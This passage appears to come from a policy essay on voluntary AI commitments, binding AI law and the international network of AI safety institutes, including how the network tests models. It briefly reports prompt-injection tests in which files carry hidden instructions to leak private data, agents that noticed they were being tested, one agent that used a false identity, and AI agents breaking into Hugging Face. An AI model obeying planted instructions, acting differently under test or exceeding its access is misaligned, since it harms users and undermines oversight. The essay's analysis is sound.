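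Thilo Hagendorff, who compared 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2020, suggested that companies use them to persuade legislators that specific laws are unnecessary. He also cited an experiment in which reading a professional code of ethics made no observable difference to how 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers resolved a series of ethical dilemmas. The experiment is good evidence that a code may not change conduct, but it does not show why companies adopt codes, since people can sincerely write one that has no effect.

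The philosopher Thomas Metzinger offered more direct evidence of motive. He served on the expert group that wrote the EU's voluntary AI ethics guidelines of 2019, and was assigned to help draft a list of "red lines" for Europe. His list included the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and their allies in the group insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines used the milder term "concerns". He called the result "ethics washing".

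The deletion is suspicious, but the guidelines did not keep red lines out of the law. Two years later, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which prohibits social scoring and several other practices. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) says that the EU adopted the Act because non-binding guidelines had limited practical effect. The paper studies the themes in 13 policy documents and gives this explanation as background, without testing it. Still, the sequence of events fits the explanation better than it fits the idea that the guidelines averted a law.

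### Codes cited as an alternative to law

The clearest case of decoy use came in November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for the large general-purpose models then called foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and suggested that the codes could follow the voluntary principles the G7 had agreed less than a month earlier in the Hiroshima process. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect.

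The argument failed. In December negotiators agreed on binding duties for these models and limited codes to explaining how to comply. The three governments were also arguing about an EU law, and no one had proposed a treaty on such models that they could have been trying to forestall.

Companies have made a milder version of the same argument. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Companies have a fair complaint when several governments demand the same information in different forms, but OpenAI's proposal would have let developers sign a voluntary agreement instead of meeting the state's requirements. The governor signed California's frontier AI law the next month.

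The September 2026 accord is harder to judge, though it has several features of a decoy. The companies it covers wrote much of it, and it has no deadlines. The companies signed it while the public and lawmakers were pressing governments to regulate, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose.

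Other evidence suggests that the accord is a first step. Its text leaves room for Congress to put its terms into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Stan's *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed. These remarks were easy to make, but they would be awkward for either man to retract if his company later cited the accord to argue against a bill.

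Some supporters like the accord because it is voluntary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard. People can sincerely prefer self-regulation without using it to mislead anyone about the need for law.

Trump did not need an accord to oppose regulation, just as the United States rejects some treaties openly. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed in June created a process for companies to share certain advanced models with the government voluntarily, Newsday reported. In September his adviser David Sacks said developers were responsible for making their technology safe, according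 to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred to discipline companies through product liability rather than official approval of models, so he was not relying on a voluntary code.

The accord would therefore be most useful as a decoy for members of Congress who want to vote against a bill without appearing indifferent to the risks. There will be a strong case for calling it a decoy if they oppose a bill by arguing that the companies have already agreed to audits, but it will have been a first step if Congress uses its four layers as the outline of a statute.

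### From promise to legal duty

The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Three months later, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the legal duty, but nobody revoked the voluntary commitments.

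The EU's rules have lasted longer. The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All four duties have counterparts in the voluntary texts of 2023, and companies scored worst on protection against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

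A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can show compliance by following it, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show it another way. The code also requires a safety framework with defined levels of risk, much like the one companies promised in Seoul.

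It is unclear how much of this the voluntary promises caused. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the five texts, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave legislators a strong reason to add rules for general-purpose models. The promises probably influenced the content of the code more than the decision to legislate, because the drafters could work from frameworks that companies had already published.

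California's law is more closely connected to the Seoul commitments. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example for making false statements about how they follow their frameworks. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Most state legislation is narrower and deals with chatbots or automated decisions, according to Duball.

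SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A company must have a framework and follow it, but it still chooses its own thresholds, much as governments choose their own climate targets under the Paris Agreement. Even so, outsiders can cite the law in court. Lawyers suing OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, have used it to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

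Congress has not done the same. Members have proposed rules for frontier AI, but according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse when the companies signed the accord. Speaker Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House report on AI legislation "obsolete" and that consensus was elusive. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws. If it succeeded without adopting equivalent federal rules, some of the American commitments that had become legal duties would be voluntary again.

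### National law and the prospects of a treaty

None of these laws requires states to do anything for each other. As with due diligence, lawmakers could pass them without other governments' consent, which removes one reason to seek a treaty. The EU made due diligence compulsory at home while opposing a treaty in Geneva, so its AI Act is weak evidence that it would support an AI treaty.

According to Golpayegani and colleagues, none of the signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention had ratified it by March 2026, about 18 months after it opened for signature. During roughly the same period, the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect, and California and New York passed their AI laws.

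Voluntary promises could still make a treaty easier to write. Chinese companies were among the signatories in Seoul, and 17 companies in China, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises through a domestic industry association in December 2024. Developers in both leading countries have therefore already accepted, in words, that they should test for dangerous capabilities and guard against misuse. Negotiators would still have to agree on common thresholds and on who may inspect a company's models, which none of the five texts settles.

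## The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched what the UK government calls the world's first at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Institute staff give a model questions or tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer, and measure how often it succeeds. Most institutes also research testing methods and write guidance for other testers.

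Ten of these bodies belong to an international network that has run three joint tests and published guidance. Its members write voluntary policy and carry out projects, so the network is not an empty institution. Governments could still use it as a decoy, as some did with the UN Guiding Principles, especially since most members can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

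The plan for a network dates from the Seoul summit. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition" to create one. They mentioned sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing tests together as possible steps, but promised none of them.

The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join separately, while Kenya joined without having signed. China neither signed nor joined, so the network includes only one of the two countries that build the most capable models.

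The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Each is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members can choose whether to share the results of their national tests, for example. The statement gives nobody power over companies and doesn't mention a treaty.

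It also omits the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose before the Paris summit. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the think tank CFG, had described the summit as a deadline that all the institutes now shared.

### The word "safety" disappears

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

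The stated purposes changed along with the names. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the new name, describes the aim as measuring and evaluating AI's capabilities and doesn't mention risks. The American centre is housed in NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.

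By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably reveals little about its work, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that American diplomats must now use the term in speeches and official titles.

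### Three joint tests

In the first exercise, just before the San Francisco launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9% on school mathematics problems, while the British got 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams then compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and limited them to different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

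Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, mostly because the Americans put more work into their instructions to the model. Neither test was a serious challenge for a leading model even then, but the institutes wanted to compare methods rather than learn about Llama.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The institutes translated questions about crime, privacy and similar subjects into ten languages and put them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers. Native speakers checked the grades and found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A separate part of the exercise tested hacking skills. For this part, the teams applied a lesson from the first exercise and saved time by agreeing on software and instructions in advance.

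The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release.

The third exercise, held in 2025 and described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent received a task and simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the task and ignored the instruction. Two other models judged each attempt, and people checked their judgements.

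The larger agent passed about 46% of the time and the smaller one about 23%. These pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. The sample was also small, with one run of 156 tasks for each model and language.

The findings about method are more useful. The judging models disagreed with people in about a quarter of cases and were usually too lenient. A few agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation. One of them filled in an application with a false identity, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly.

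Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly increased its success. But agents encountered faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low.

The United States helped lead the first of the three exercises and analysed data for the second, but it is not among the named participants in the third. The third exercise identified the models only by letter, so no company had to answer for a bad result.

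### From tests to guidance

In February 2026, members of the network published a list of points they agreed on. For example, they agreed that testers should state their purpose beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they had not settled, such as how much to publish about dangerous capabilities.

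The network's first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July 2026. It is a manual for independent testers on how to choose existing tests, run them and find errors. It does not cover agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or studies of whether AI makes people better at causing harm. It also gives no guidance on interpreting results, although members had planned in 2024 to develop shared ways of doing so. Members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

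The manual is competent and modest. It reasonably begins with the simplest tests, which new testers are likely to run first, but a government that followed all of it would still not know when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Money, staff and legal powers

| Member | Funding | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million at first, with yearly funding promised until 2030 | None |
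| United States | $10 million a year | None |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | None |
| Singapore | S$50 million in 2022 to set up the body that became its institute | None |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the AI Act |

Most of these figures come from a 2024 brief by CFG, which could not establish what Japan and France were spending. The American figure has not changed since. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts it at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

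Institutes without legal powers depend on companies' consent. Some companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, which means that the companies were choosing who would test them.

The EU AI Office is the exception, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it. In 2024, however, the Office was slow to recruit, so at least at the start, the network's legal power and technical strength were in different institutions. More than 100 days after its launch, the Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist, while the British institute had quickly hired well-known researchers.

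The American centre has had more trouble keeping staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it more money.

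### Would shared measurement help a treaty?

If a treaty limited the capabilities of AI models, its members would have to agree on whether a given model exceeded the limit. The first joint exercise shows how hard that could be. Suppose a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 93% on the mathematics test. Based on the initial results, Singapore would have found Llama below the limit, while Britain and the United States would have found it above. The three institutes needed only to compare code to resolve the difference, but rival governments in a treaty dispute might not have shared theirs.

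Common methods would therefore help negotiators, much as the mercury partnership's technical work did once treaty talks had begun, but they would not be enough. The joint tests relied on cooperation between friendly institutes, whereas treaty inspectors would need access to unreleased models whose owners might want to hide something. Inspectors would also have to deal with models that behave differently when tested. A treaty that capped computing power, like the one Finke describes, would depend more on tracking chips and data centres than on test scores.

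China's absence is a bigger obstacle. The network has tested models in Mandarin, with Australia running one version of the test, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept methods it did not help write. The mission statement would allow members to invite China, but the American position makes an invitation unlikely. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the centre takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

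Official statements support this reading only indirectly. In Seoul, leaders said they wanted reliable evidence to inform policy and hoped to promote international standards. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the British institute, said in December 2025 that because AI systems are used globally, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". None of these statements mentions a treaty, and NIST refers to voluntary standards.

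### Testing as reassurance

On the other reading, voluntary testing lets governments say that somebody is dealing with the problem. The British government came close to this when it announced the network's new name. It described public trust as vital to the adoption of AI, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress". If people trust AI because an institute has tested it, they may not realise that the institute saw only what companies agreed to show. Companies control most of the access to their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on testers they select. That is too strong, since government institutes test some models.

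The network promotes trust, but none of its founding texts or later announcements cites its work as a reason to reject a treaty or a law, which would be the most informative sign of a decoy. The nearest example is OpenAI's request that California accept a federal safety agreement in place of state requirements.

The American government's conduct also fits the second reading poorly, because a government that wanted to reassure the public with tests would presumably advertise them. The American centre instead stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting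 date. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

Britain would be a better test because the Labour Party promised, before the 2024 election, binding regulation of the companies that make the most advanced models. If a Labour minister cited the British institute's voluntary testing as a reason to abandon that promise, the institute would be acting as a domestic decoy, however good its research.

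### What to watch for

A legal right to test models before release would most clearly increase an institute's authority, and among the members only the EU now has anything like it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal testing role in October. A secure budget would help the centre survive, but it matters more whether the centre could test a model whose developer refused.

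Publishing results that companies dislike would be another good sign. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to give outside testers full editorial control and never to make payment depend on the findings. Government institutes could adopt the same standard. They have good reasons to withhold some details, such as instructions for defeating safeguards, but they could still report that a named model failed without explaining how. The American centre is still publishing methods, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a new draft in November 2026. Publishing methods rarely embarrasses anyone, so it is weak evidence of independence.

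Members could also agree on which test results would trigger action, such as delaying a release or informing other governments. The French institute has advised testers with limited resources to decide beforehand which results would change their next step. If the network applied that advice to dangerous capabilities, it would start work on the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be an obvious occasion to present them.
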